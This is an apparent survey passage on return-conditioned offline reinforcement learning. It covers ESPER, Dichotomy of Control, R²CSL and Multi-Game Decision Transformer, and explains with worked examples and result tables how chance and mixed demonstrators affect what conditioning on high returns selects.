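### ESPER: conditioning on a cluster's average

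The theorem suggests replacing the return with a label that contains no information about luck. Paster and colleagues do this in three phases with a method called ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations).

First, a network reads each recorded trajectory and assigns it to a cluster c. Two other networks judge the assignment. One tries to predict the demonstrator's actions from the state and the cluster, and the other tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training chooses clusters that minimise

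−β₁ log p(aₜ | sₜ, c) + β₂ log p(sₜ₊₁ | h, aₜ, c)

averaged over the data, where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two terms. The first term favours clusters that help to predict actions. The second penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment does. The training is adversarial in that the state predictor keeps learning to exploit the cluster label while the clustering network keeps changing the labels to make them useless for that purpose. With the second term alone, putting every trajectory in a single cluster would be a perfect solution, so the method needs the first term to keep the clusters apart.

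In the second phase, another network learns the average return of each cluster. The third phase is ordinary return conditioning, except that the cluster's average replaces the episode's actual return.

In the gambling task, the clusters can be the three actions, whose average returns are −5, −2.5 and 1. Winning and losing a₁ gambles then both have the label −2.5, and a request for a return of 1 matches only the safe action.

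Paster and colleagues suggest thinking of the clusters as "datasets each generated by distinct policies in the same environment". On that view, ESPER infers which policy produced each episode, estimates that policy's average return, and lets the user choose by that average. The clusters resemble the hidden code in *InfoGAIL*, but ESPER also scores each one, so the user needn't try them all.

In the earlier two-road example, an agent asked for a return of 10 took the novice's worse road a fifth of the time and succeeded in 68% of episodes. If a failure scores 0, the skilled demonstrator averages 8 and the novice 2. If ESPER's clusters separate the two demonstrators, an agent asked for an average of 8 imitates only the skilled one and succeeds 80% of the time.

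However, the clusters need not match real demonstrators. ESPER can split the gambling data into three "policies" even though one random policy produced all of it. Choosing among the three reweights that one demonstrator's actions, although the method treats them as separate demonstrators. Each cluster captures a consistent way of behaving, which matches a particular person or program only if each of them behaves distinctively. The cluster is still a much closer guide to the demonstrator's identity than the raw return, which mixes how somebody played with how lucky they were.

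### Scores on three games of chance

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used offline method. CQL estimates the average return that follows each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are missing from the data. Because it uses averages, a single lucky episode has limited influence.

Besides the gambling task, the experiments include Connect Four and a version of 2048. In Connect Four, players drop tiles into columns and try to line up four. The opponent's weakness is that, with a probability of 20%, it does not play in the rightmost column. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In 2048, the player slides and merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random, and in this version the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The best possible average is 1 on all three tasks. The table gives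 each method's best average score over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |
| CQL | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |

Decision Transformer's gambling score is close to the calculated value of −0.17, given the spread between runs. In Connect Four, some recorded wins came from games in which the opponent failed to block on the right, so when asked for a win, the model plays as if the opponent will make the same mistake again. CQL did even worse in Connect Four, so working with averages does not guarantee good play. ESPER's lead over CQL on 2048 is modest, given that there were only three runs.

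Paster and colleagues add on the paper's project page that ESPER improved with more data on these tasks while the return-conditioned agent did not. They also report that the clusters corresponded to random and expert behaviour in 2048, and to winning and losing behaviour in Connect Four. The 2048 result is the best sign in this work that removing luck from the label leaves something like a choice between demonstrators of different skill. However, they describe it only briefly and don't report how often the clusters matched the source of each recording.

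### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, enforce the same separation without going through an average return. Their model learns a label z for each stretch of a recorded episode, computed from what happened next, and predicts actions from the history and z. The label may contain anything about the demonstrator's future actions but nothing about chance. They express this with mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when it doesn't help at all. With rₜ for the reward at step t, the requirement is

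MI(rₜ ; z | h, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | h, aₜ) = 0

where h includes the present state. To enforce it, a further network learns to distinguish the reward and next state that really occurred from others drawn at random, with z among its inputs. Training penalises the label for any help it gives to that network.

A value network learns the average return that goes with each label. At run time the program samples many labels and acts on the one with the highest estimated value, so the user doesn't specify a return. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the agent's actual average return if the data reflect the real environment and the networks fit the data perfectly.

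Dichotomy of Control tested its method on a choice between two slot machines. The better machine pays out with probability 1 − p, but the recorded policy chose it with probability only p. When p = 0.1, the better machine pays 90% of the time and appears in 10% of the data, so its wins make up 9% of all episodes. The worse machine pays 10% of the time and appears in 90% of the data, so its wins also make up 9%. An agent asked for a win therefore picks each machine half the time and wins half its games, when it could win 90%. Cloning only the winning episodes gives the same result. The Dichotomy of Control method came close to the best possible score at every p tested.

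We could replace the two machines with an expert who supplied a tenth of the recordings and a novice who supplied the rest. The novice's lucky wins would then be as numerous as the expert's earned ones, so conditioning on a win would not distinguish between them. How well return conditioning selects a skilled demonstrator therefore depends on both how common that demonstrator is and how much chance the task involves.

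FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent often slips sideways, showed a related pattern. The recordings came from a trained policy with some of its actions replaced by random ones. At 30% random actions, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness, and at 70%, Decision Transformer was barely better than plain cloning.

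Yang and colleagues also criticise ESPER's clustering. ESPER's adversary predicts states but not rewards, so if a payoff is random and leaves no trace in the state, nothing stops a cluster from collecting the lucky payoffs. (Paster and colleagues define reward as a fixed function of state and action, which excludes such cases from their theory.)

For the question of selection, a more important objection is that ESPER gives its policy only a cluster's average return, which specifies a level of skill. The policy cannot distinguish two clusters with the same average, so it blends them even if their behaviour is very different. If one demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, ESPER may separate them in its first phase but blend them in its second. Dichotomy of Control can keep them apart because it gives its policy the label itself, which is closer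 to specifying a particular way of playing.

Yang and colleagues also give a counterexample to a version of the theorem in which the policy sees only the current state. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice in a deterministic environment. One cluster holds the episodes in which it chose the same number both times, and the other holds those in which it switched. A policy without memory, conditioned on the first cluster, picks each number half the time at both steps, so it switches in half its episodes. A policy that remembers its first choice can repeat it, and the theorem as given above assumes such a policy. A memoryless agent can change demonstrators halfway through an episode for the same reason.

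### An expert, a medium policy and a noisy network

Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, came closer to testing the question of demonstrators, because they knew which policy had produced each recorded episode. Their simulated mobile network has three base stations and five moving users. At each step the agent can raise or lower the signal strength that a user needs to connect to each station, and the reward reflects the users' data rates. The data are 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a medium one.

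They compared Decision Transformer, CQL and a critic-guided Decision Transformer, whose critic steers training towards actions with high expected returns. They varied how freely the users moved, removed parts of the data, and in one test added fading, random changes in signal strength that affect the reward but do not appear in the state. As in D4RL, a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

| Condition | Decision Transformer | Critic-guided | CQL |
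|---|---|---|---|
| Limited movement | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Free movement | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Free movement, half the medium episodes removed | 81.7 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| Free movement, half of both removed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| Free movement, half the expert episodes removed | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Free movement with fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

The three methods perform equally when there is little randomness. When users move freely, the returns of the two policies overlap much more, and the medium policy sometimes beats the expert by chance.

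Removing half of the expert episodes raises the medium policy's share of the data from a half to two thirds, so more of the high returns come from lucky medium episodes. Removing half of the medium episodes as well restores the balance, and the formula for the demonstrator weight predicts that Decision Transformer should then recover, even with less data. Its score does rise, from 59.9 to 73.2, while CQL, which doesn't condition on the return, barely changes. Helson and colleagues give the same explanation, that with too few expert examples the model may overfit to lucky medium episodes.

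Each number is an average of 30 test episodes with a standard deviation of around 50 points, so its standard error is about 9 points and the 13-point recovery could be chance. The critic-guided model shows the same order, which is slight evidence that the recovery is real. The 46-point gap between Decision Transformer and CQL under fading is less likely to be noise. Most of that gap disappears once a critic supplies expected returns.

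A high return can also depend on how an opponent happens to play. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) trained agents on games between two random players, then tested them against an opponent who plays as well as possible. In one game, a safe move always pays 8. A risky move can lead to a payoff of 15, but a good opponent's reply leaves only a 10% chance of reaching it, which makes the risky move worth at most 6 on average. An agent asked for a return of 15 still chooses the risky move, because no other move ever pays 15.

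An earlier variant of Decision Transformer conditions on the return against the worst possible opponent, but it doesn't account for how unlikely the 15 is and makes the same mistake. Tang and colleagues conditioned on the expected return against the best opponent instead, and their agent had the highest worst-case score averaged over five such games. The risky move isn't always a mistake, because against the random opponent in the recordings it is worth 10.5 on average if the agent plays well afterwards. The high returns depended partly on whom the demonstrators had played.

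### How much the usual benchmarks hide

Paster and colleagues observe that most offline benchmarks, such as the simulated walking robots and Atari, are deterministic or close to it. Researchers who want to see the failure usually have to add randomness themselves. When Yang and colleagues added noise to the actions of Hopper, HalfCheetah and other robots, their method generally beat Decision Transformer, with a clearer lead on the harder robots. Helson and colleagues added fading to their simulator. In a separate test on a simulated moon landing, Decision Transformer lost 7 points only after they added wind.

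In the Decision Transformer results, luck can't explain much of the gain on mixed robot data or the two levels of performance on Walker. Both remain evidence about demonstrators and their actions, but they are poor evidence about how well return conditioning would work in tasks with more chance. Paster and colleagues list driving, navigating an unknown environment and holding a conversation as realistic tasks of that kind.

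Russo points out that when a language model writes, each new token is added to the text so far, so the transitions are deterministic and there are no lucky transitions to select. This applies to a model writing an answer from start to finish. But in a conversation, the other person's replies are part of the environment, and a conversation that went well may have gone well because of them.

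## How far conditioning can improve on the demonstrators

In a task without chance, a high return cannot be luck, so return conditioning can produce behaviour much better than that in its training data. In the example Chen and colleagues use to introduce Decision Transformer, an agent must reach a goal in a directed graph, a set of 20 points joined by one-way links. The reward is −1 for each step until the agent arrives, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps still needed. The model was trained on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, and it reached the goal by paths close to the shortest possible.

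A single random walker produced all the data, so there was no better demonstrator to select. Many short paths already occurred within longer recorded walks, and the model only had to reproduce them. But 15.8% of the generated paths appeared in no recorded walk. The model produced this new behaviour by joining pieces of different walks.

Unusually, the user did not set the target return in this example. The model also predicted returns, giving a probability at every node to each possible number of remaining steps. Chen and colleagues multiplied the probability of a k-step path by (11 − k)¹⁰, which favours a two-step path over a five-step one by a factor of 58, and took the target from the result. This gave the model a new, optimistic target at every node. They did not use this method in their other experiments, and stitching is much harder without it.

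### When an agent gets the return it is asked for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how close the ordinary procedure comes to the requested return, assuming unlimited data and a model that learns the data perfectly. Episodes last H steps, and each step pays between 0 and 1. Let f(s) be the target in state s. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Return coverage:* from every starting state s₁, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earn exactly the requested return f(s₁).
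- *Near-determinism:* every action has one usual result, meaning a particular reward and next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- *A consistent target:* the target falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state.

If J is the agent's average return, then

average of f(s₁) − J ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

The left side is the shortfall between the requested return and the return achieved. In a fully deterministic task ε is zero, so there is no shortfall, and an agent asked for the best possible return achieves it. A little randomness can cause a large shortfall if the requested return is rare, because luck can then account for a larger share of the episodes that earned it. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 when a tenth of the episodes earned the requested return. When only a hundredth did, the bound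 is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return over ten steps and so guarantees nothing.

The theorem allows an agent to do much better than its demonstrators' average. However, its return coverage condition requires that some recorded episode achieved the requested return. The guarantee therefore extends only to the return of the best episode in the data, and that episode may be too rare to learn from.

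Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which an agent first chooses between two branches. In the better branch, each correct step earns a reward of 1, and the behaviour policy takes the correct step a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, each correct step earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time. A return of k needs k correct steps in the better branch and 2k in the worse one, so the probabilities of reaching it through each branch are proportional to 0.1ᵏ and 0.25ᵏ. Conditioning on a return of 3 therefore makes the worse branch about 16 times as likely as the better one. The Walker agent that scored about 70 when asked for 100 may have failed for the same reason.

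Only a return above H/2, the maximum for the worse branch, identifies the better branch. Observing such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for an episode of H = 20 steps. Dynamic programming, the basis of most other offline methods, does not require a complete good episode. It estimates the value of a state from the next reward plus the value of the following state, so each good step only has to occur somewhere in the data.

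Brandfonbrener and colleagues used 100 recorded random walks of a point drifting towards the upper right of a plane, with a goal region in the centre. They scored this kind of movement in three ways. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned agents did well, though not as well as IQL, a method based on dynamic programming. When only the goal region gave a reward, they struggled. In the third version, each step in a ring around the goal gave a reward of -1, and because the ring was larger than the goal, nearly every walk that reached the goal had a negative return. Return-conditioned agents then failed to earn a positive return.

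The D4RL results depended on the data in a similar way. Dynamic programming did clearly better in mazes that a simulated ant has to cross, where the recorded behaviour was highly random. Decision Transformer did better than the dynamic programming methods on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, but they matched it on 5,000 expert recordings of the same task.

### Why a consistent target prevents stitching

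A consistent target limits the agent to returns that whole recorded episodes earned. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an example with one state, three actions, three steps and three recorded episodes, which have returns of 80, 81 and 75. The individual rewards in the table below are invented to match those totals.

| Recorded episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
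|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₁, a₁ | 32 | 24 | 24 | 80 |
| a₂, a₂, a₂ | 46 | 20 | 15 | 81 |
| a₃, a₃, a₃ | 20 | 25 | 30 | 75 |

The highest recorded return is 81, which only the second episode earned. If a user requests 81, the agent plays a₂ and receives 46, which leaves a target of 35. Only the second episode has a return-to-go of 35 at this step, so the agent plays a₂ again, and then a third time, for a total of 81. Playing a₂ once and then a₃ twice would have earned 46 + 25 + 30 = 101, but requesting 101 does not help because no recorded episode earned that much.

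Liu and colleagues drop the consistency condition. Their method, R²CSL, sets the target at each step to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state at that step, regardless of what is left of the old target. In the example, the first target is still 81 and the first action is still a₂. At the second step, the recorded returns-to-go are 48, 35 and 55, so the target is 55 and the agent takes a₃. At the third step, the target is 30, and the agent takes a₃ again and finishes with a return of 101. In deterministic tasks, this method never does worse than the best consistent target.

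If the three episodes came from three demonstrators, the agent would have followed the second for one step and the third for the rest. The request still selects among demonstrators, but it selects again at every step, and no demonstrator played the whole episode. The graph example worked in much the same way, with a new target at each node.

Looking ahead once in this way does not always find the best path. Suppose the first episode's rewards had instead been 60, 10 and 10. Its return would still be 80, so the method would still open with a₂, although opening with a₁ and then switching to a₃ would give a return of 115. Liu and colleagues therefore also describe a way to relabel the data. Working backwards, it replaces each step's return-to-go with the step's reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state, if that sum is higher. The first episode's label rises from 80 to 115,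 and the agent opens with a₁. They prove that, in a deterministic task, H − 1 passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. With that many passes, the method closely resembles dynamic programming.

In large tasks few states occur twice, so the program cannot look up the highest recorded return. Instead, a second network estimates it as a high quantile of the returns. The right quantile depends on how rare success is. In a small maze where 10% of the episodes reached the goal, the 0.95 quantile led to stitching and the 0.85 quantile did not. Since 90% of the episodes failed, the 0.85 quantile is still a failure's return. When 1% of the episodes succeeded, the method needed the 0.99 quantile.

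On the nine D4RL walking datasets, R²CSL averaged 66.9 with a small network, while the same kind of network with one of three fixed targets averaged between 54.5 and 58.2. Choosing the best of the three targets separately for each dataset gives an average of 65.2, so most of R²CSL's gain came from not having to search for a target rather than from stitching. With Decision Transformer's network, R²CSL raised the average only from 74.7 to 76.4.

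The ant mazes are a better test of stitching. On one medium-sized maze, Decision Transformer scored 0 and the version with R²CSL's targets scored 3.4. A further version, trained with value estimates from dynamic programming, scored about 50. R²CSL's targets made stitching possible in principle, but nearly all the improvement in this hard maze came from the value estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists tasks that require combining fragments of trajectories as a weak point of pure sequence modelling.

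R²CSL has the same problem with luck. In the gambling task, it would request a return of 5, the highest on record, and so always take the worst gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type can fail when outcomes depend on chance, and they leave the problem open.

### What imitating success optimises

While these results concern the best policy that conditioning might reach, Russo worked out how much a single round of conditioning improves on the policy that produced the data. The analysis applies when each episode either succeeds or fails and the model learns to imitate only the successes.

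Let π₀ be the behaviour policy, V(s) its success rate from state s, and Q(s, a) its success rate after taking action a there. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates success is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds 20% more often than average from that state becomes 20% more probable. How much this helps depends on how far the success rates of the available actions differ. Russo measures the difference with action-influence, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q(s, a) to its mean, where actions are drawn from π₀:

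I(s) = ( standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s) )²

Action-influence is zero if the behaviour policy always does the same thing in s, or if all its actions succeed equally often.

The change in the policy can be measured with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σₐ (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

which grows quickly when π₊ gives substantial probability to an action that was rare under π₀. Russo proved that at every state

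relative improvement = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s)

Here the relative improvement is the gain in success rate, divided by V(s), from choosing one action with π₊ and then continuing with π₀. An agent that uses π₊ throughout gains at least as much, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

Russo also showed that π₊ is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods maximise improvement while keeping the new policy within a set distance of the old one. They estimate the improvement as if the new policy would visit the same states as the old one, which is accurate only for small changes. Success conditioning maximises the same estimate. It measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that successful episodes visit, and limits this distance to the action-influence, averaged in the same way. The data therefore determine the limit, which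 the user chooses in other trust-region methods.

A choice between two slot machines shows how cautious this makes the method. The first machine pays out 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, and the behaviour policy plays each half the time. Among the wins, 49.5% came from the first machine and 50.5% from the second, so those are the new probabilities. The success rate rises from 0.5 to

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

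Always playing the second machine would give 0.505, so conditioning has closed 1% of the gap. The action-influence, (0.005 / 0.5)², the relative improvement, 0.00005 / 0.5, and the chi-squared divergence all equal 0.0001. Even with enough data to show clearly that the second machine is better, success conditioning only shifts the probabilities in proportion to the success rates instead of always choosing that machine.

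The same formula shows how much selection among demonstrators can achieve, if we treat the choice of demonstrator as the first action of the episode. The earlier pair, with success rates of 80% and 20%, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The influence is therefore 0.36, and 0.5 × 1.36 gives the same 68% as before. If two demonstrators succeeded 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a request for success would hardly favour either.

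Conditioning also has trouble selecting a rare expert. Since Q(s, a) cannot exceed 1, conditioning multiplies a probability by at most 1/V(s). If half of all episodes succeed, an expert who never fails but supplied 1% of the data gets a weight of only 2%. If 5% succeed, the same expert gets a weight of 20%. Conditioning therefore separates experts from other demonstrators better when few demonstrators can meet the request.

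### Repeating the procedure

One could repeatedly collect new episodes with the improved policy, keep the successes and train again. Russo left open whether this process converges to a good policy or gets stuck. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took.

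For a single choice, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to its original probability times its success rate raised to the power k. On the two slot machines, the odds in favour of the better one after k rounds are (0.505 / 0.495)ᵏ, so they take about 230 rounds to reach 99 to 1. If the machines paid out 80% and 20% of the time, four rounds would be enough.

Brun and Sun's result applies to exact updates. In practice, each round needs fresh episodes from the latest policy, and an offline agent has only the first round's recordings, so it can't simply repeat the procedure. Even where repetition is possible, it can't introduce an action that no demonstrator took. It can still combine demonstrators' actions in new ways, because the best actions in different states may come from different demonstrators.

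### Raising the bar

Users of return conditioning usually ask for a high return, which is stricter than asking for success. Russo analyses the related practice of counting an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, and compares it with a way of labelling successes that doesn't distort the objective. For rewards between 0 and 1, an episode with a reward of 0.7 gets the label "success" with probability 0.7, so the success rate equals the average reward.

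The example has 100 slot machines, or arms, and a behaviour policy that plays each equally often. One arm has an average reward of 0.9, with most results close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 and are volatile, with most results near 0 or 1. Russo plots how the improvement changes with the threshold. The table gives a rough calculation of the same effect, which treats the 99 volatile arms as identical, although their volatility varies in Russo's example.

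| What counts as success | Probability of the steady arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Labels in proportion to reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the gain from proportional labels. The steady arm passes it about 92% of the time and a volatile arm about 30% of the time, so the threshold separates them more sharply than average reward does. At a threshold of 0.99, a volatile arm passes about 6% of the time and the steady arm almost never does, so conditioning gives a lower average reward than no conditioning.

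Russo expresses the trade-off as a ratio. Let Ĩ(s) be the action-influence measured with the threshold and I(s) the action-influence measured with the true objective. Then

(gain with the threshold) / (gain with the true objective) = √(Ĩ(s) / I(s)) × correlation

where the correlation is between how good each action looks under the threshold and how good it really is. Raising the threshold tends to increase the first factor, but eventually the correlation falls and can become negative. This fits the guarantee that conditioning never does harm, because the guarantee applies to whatever the user defines as success. An agent conditioned on rewards above 0.99 does earn them more often, but its average reward falls.

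If each arm stands for a demonstrator, a demanding but realistic request favours the steady expert. An extreme request still selects among demonstrators, but it favours the wrong ones, erratic players who occasionally do brilliantly.

### Mixtures of demonstrators need a memory

Russo assumes that the behaviour policy depends only on the current state, but notes that this fails when a mixture of policies collected the data, and that the state must then include the full history. This is because an action's success rate in such data also reflects which policies tend to take it and how well they perform afterwards.

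In a longer version of the two-road example, the skilled demonstrator begins with a shortcut that fails half the time, and the novice begins with a path that never fails. Both routes lead to the same crossing, where the skilled demonstrator goes north and the novice goes south, with the same 80% and 20% chances of an open road as before. The skilled demonstrator succeeds in 40% of episodes and the novice in 20%, for an average of 30%. The best plan combines the novice's path with the north road and succeeds 80% of the time.

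An agent that remembers its path and is asked for success takes the shortcut two thirds of the time, because two thirds of the recorded successes began with it. At the crossing, the agent uses its history to identify the demonstrator it has been imitating, and it continues on that demonstrator's road. It succeeds in ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 20% ≈ 33% of episodes. Russo's identity gives the same rate, since the two success rates imply an influence of 1/9.

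An agent without memory also takes the shortcut two thirds of the time. At the crossing it goes north two thirds of the time whichever way it came, and it succeeds in 40% of episodes. It does better because it sometimes combines the safe path with the north road. But its preference for the shortcut is a mistake. It succeeds from the crossing 60% of the time, so its overall success rate would be 60% if it always took the safe path and 30% if it always took the shortcut. The shortcut looked better in the data only because the person who took it later chose the better road.

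When the agent has memory, the success rates in the data match what it will achieve, and Russo's guarantee holds. The agent then behaves as the selection hypothesis predicts, adopting one demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones. Without memory, it can mix demonstrators within an episode, which can help or hurt its performance, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same tension in a test of stitching. Some of their recordings began at the agent's starting point and moved upwards without reaching the goal. Others began on the left and went to the goal, crossing the first group's route. The small network from *RvS*, which sees only the current state, did almost as well as dynamic programming. Decision Transformer failed completely, because its history matched the first group's and no recording in that group turned towards the goal.

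The formula for the demonstrator weight gives the same result, because no request can restore the weight of a demonstrator whom the history has already ruled out. Memory did not cause this harm in the graph example, presumably because a random walker's past steps don't help predict the next one.

The small network's success had little to do with the requested return, however. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a third group of recordings that left the starting point to the right, the small network failed too. In the first test it had followed the usual behaviour upwards until it met the route to the goal, but with the added recordings the usual behaviour led elsewhere.

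### From exact policies to trained networks

Most of these results describe a model that reproduces the conditional probabilities in its data exactly. For a network that only comes close, Russo gives a bound for tasks with deterministic transitions. If the network's prediction loss on successful episodes, summed over an episode, exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to ten percentage points. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that excess averages only 0.00002 per step, so the bound is of little use for long episodes unless the network is extremely accurate. The bound is looser when transitions involve chance, because the successful recordings include lucky states that the agent will reach less often.

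Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the effect of limited data. In their bound, the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound grows as the requested return becomes rarer. It applies only to returns that occur in the data, and neither analysis covers requests beyond that range.

Both analyses also assume that the network outputs a probability for each action. The guarantee that conditioning does no harm therefore does not cover the robot version of Decision Transformer, which outputs an average action.

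Return conditioning can be easier for a network to learn than dynamic programming. *Free from Bellman Completeness* describes an environment where dynamic programming needs a network that grows in proportion to the number of states, while return conditioning needs only a network of constant width. The paper also proposes adding stitching to return conditioning by training on episodes generated by a learned model of the environment.

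Russo suggests a way to estimate the improvement without running new episodes. Because improvement equals policy change, one can compare the action probabilities of the original and the conditioned model on recorded successes. Russo leaves open how well this works in realistic training. For an exact policy, a small difference means that the demonstrators' choices had little effect on success. For a trained network, it could also mean that the network makes little use of the return. Weak use of the return probably contributed to Decision Transformer's modest result on Hopper's Medium data.

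## Multi-Game Decision Transformer: choosing expert play from pooled Atari data

In the graph example, Decision Transformer predicted which returns were possible from each node and took an optimistic one as its target. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) used a similar procedure on a much larger scale. It trained one network on recordings from 41 Atari games and used it to set a new target at every step, so nobody had to work out a good score for each game.

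### A ladder of demonstrators in every game

The recordings come from a collection that *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. It logs the play of DQN agents, which learn by trial and error to estimate the value of each action, throughout their training. For each game, Lee and colleagues used two training runs, taking a million steps from each of 50 successive versions of the agent per run. Across all games, this comes to 4.1 billion steps. The demonstrators for each game therefore range from beginner to expert. The team did not filter the recordings by quality, and the network's input does not identify which version was playing.

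The networks have 10, 40 or 200 million parameters, and the largest took eight days to train on 64 of Google's AI chips. The input covers only four time steps, so the network has little history from which to recognise a demonstrator. Each step contains the screen, cut into 36 patches, then the return-to-go, the action and the reward. Because the return comes after the screen, the network can learn to predict it. Rewards in the training data are capped at 1, so a return counts scoring events rather than points. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100.

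### How the model sets its own target

A model trained on the whole ladder predicts a wide range of returns, most of them mediocre. To get expert play, Lee and colleagues adapted a method for steering a language model's text with a classifier. They wanted the returns that an expert would go on to achieve, given the history h. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to the probability of each return R times the probability that play leading to R is expert play. The network supplies the first factor. For the second, they assumed a formula that rises exponentially with the return:

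p(R | h, expert) ∝ p(R | h) · exp(κ (R + 20) / 120)

Here 120 is the width of the range of returns, and κ, which sets how much extra weight the formula gives high returns, is 10. Each extra 12 points of return therefore multiplies the weight by about 2.7.

At each step, the network reads the screen and outputs a probability for every possible return. The program multiplies these probabilities by the exponential factor and draws a target return from the result. The network then takes this target as input and outputs probabilities for the actions, from which the program draws one. The program draws a new target at every step instead of subtracting rewards from the old one.

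Suppose the network expects one of three returns, typical of a beginner, a middling player and an expert:

| Return still to come | Network's probability | Exponential factor | Product | Chance of becoming the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.30 | 148.4 | 44.5 | 9.6% |
| 80 | 0.10 | 4,160 | 416.0 | 89.7% |

The expert's return has a probability of only 10%, but it becomes the target nine times out of ten. A return of 100 has an even larger factor, about 22,000, but if the network assigns it a probability of one in a million, the product is only 0.02 and it almost never becomes the target. The target therefore stays among returns to which the network assigns a reasonable probability. If the agent loses a life and high returns become unlikely, the target falls.

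This protection depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions. If the network wrongly assigned a 1% probability to a return of 100, that return would become the target about a third of the time.

A simpler rule worked about as well in the team's tests: draw 128 returns from the network's own predictions and use the highest.

### What the formula does to the demonstrator weight

Averaged over the targets that the program might draw, and assuming the network has learned its data perfectly, the weight on demonstrator k becomes

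p(k | h, expert) = p(k | h) · E[exp(R/12) | h, k] / E[exp(R/12) | h]

where E is the average over the returns that followed. Every increase in a demonstrator's returns raises its weight. This avoids the problem in the Walker example, where a request for exactly 100 favoured the medium policy.

The formula still gives extra weight to lucky results. Suppose one demonstrator always gets 14 more points, while another gets 0 or 24 with equal probability. The first has the higher average score, 14 against 12, but its average factor is only 3.2, compared with 4.2 for the second. Chance affected these recordings because at each step the game had a 25% probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using its new one.

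### Conditioning against cloning

Lee and colleagues scaled scores so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%, then averaged the middle half of the games. The conditioned model scored 126%, while the recorded play averaged 101%. A behaviour-cloning model of the same size, without returns, scored about 66%, calculated from the paper's raw scores. *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) likewise describes the conditioned model's advantage as almost twofold. Lee and colleagues report that the conditioned model beat the clone in 31 of the 41 games, but their table of raw scores shows it ahead in 35, sometimes by as little as 101.5 to 101.0.

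The clone did much worse than its own data, which is odd because a perfect clone should roughly match the average. One possible reason is that a clone with only four steps of memory switches demonstrators mid-game, and a single beginner's move may lose a life. If so, much of the benefit of conditioning came from keeping the model's play close to that of the best demonstrators throughout a game, which is a form of selection among demonstrators.

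Another way to get expert play is to filter the data. Lee and colleagues tested this with 40-million-parameter models, keeping only the best tenth of the episodes in each game. Filtering improved cloning, but the conditioned model did better with all the data than with the best tenth, and it also beat the filtered clone. The original Decision Transformer tests gave a similar result on small Atari datasets, where a shortage of data could explain it. That explanation is weaker here, because a tenth of this collection is still about 400 million steps. Lee and colleagues suggest that poor play is more varied and helps the network learn more about the games and the consequences of bad decisions.

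This result rules out the simplest account, that conditioning only acts as a filter. But it leaves open whether the conditioned model plays like the late versions of the agent, having learned the games better by training on all of them, or combines moves from several versions. The procedure would allow such combinations because it sets a new target at every step, much as R²CSL does.

### Better than the best recorded game?

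The data's 101% is an average over demonstrators of all skill levels, and the best of them score higher, so the model's 126% is not by itself evidence of new behaviour. The team therefore also compared the model's three best episodes in each game with the best score in the training data, and found significant improvements in a number of games.

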